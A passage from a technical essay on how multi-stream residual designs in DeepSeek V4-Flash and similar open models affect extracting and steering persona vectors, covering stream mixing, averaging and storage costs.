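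Steering a single stream is risky for the same reason. The streams barely mix after the first 22 layers. Removing B's mixing from the later layers raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, while removing it from the earlier layers raised perplexity by 41%. A vector added to one stream late in the network therefore tends to stay in that stream. If a later layer reads streams 0 to 3 with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the same vector has five times as much weight in that layer's input when added to stream 2 as when added to stream 0.

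Averaging the streams avoids that choice but loses information. After the first layer, the mean cosine similarity between streams was about 0.4. If all four streams were equally long and every pair equally similar, each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.74 to their average. A persona that was encoded as a difference between two streams could disappear from the average.

Storage gives no reason to choose in advance. At two bytes per number, one average for every stream at every layer of V4-Flash would take up

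43 layers × 4 streams × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB

Researchers can save all four and compute the sum afterwards. They would have to record AX separately, because its weights vary from token to token. They could then compare how well each version separates characters in new responses.

Mixing itself is unlikely to distort persona vectors much. When Zhao and colleagues gave every token the same average mixing table in the early layers, perplexity rose by only 0.2%. If role-play resembles ordinary text in this respect, a persona prompt should have little effect through the mixing table B.

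Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 120 and 360 million parameters, in which a single stream dominated and held most of the interpretable features. That result does not carry over to V4-Flash, where a researcher who read only one stream would miss much of what the model does.

Two other features of V4 should make persona work easier. In its first few layers, a fixed rule chooses experts based on the token alone, so neither a persona prompt nor a steering vector can change which experts process a given token. DeepSeek also wrote GPU kernels that give exactly the same results at any batch size, which should largely eliminate the small rounding differences that switch experts between runs.

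### Other open models and the closed frontier

Other developers are adopting similar designs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with Attention Residuals in blocks. Zhao and colleagues also mention Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams that never mix, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four branches with learned gates. Persona researchers may soon have to adapt their methods for most new open models, and the changes will differ from model to model.

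It is not publicly known whether closed frontier models use anything similar. Anthropic measures steering strength for Claude Opus 4.6 in units of the average length of an activation. That unit is easiest to define for a single stream but would also work with a sum of several, so it does not settle the question. If Claude has a plain stream, Kimi K2.5 is a closer match for steering experiments than K3, even though K3 is more capable.
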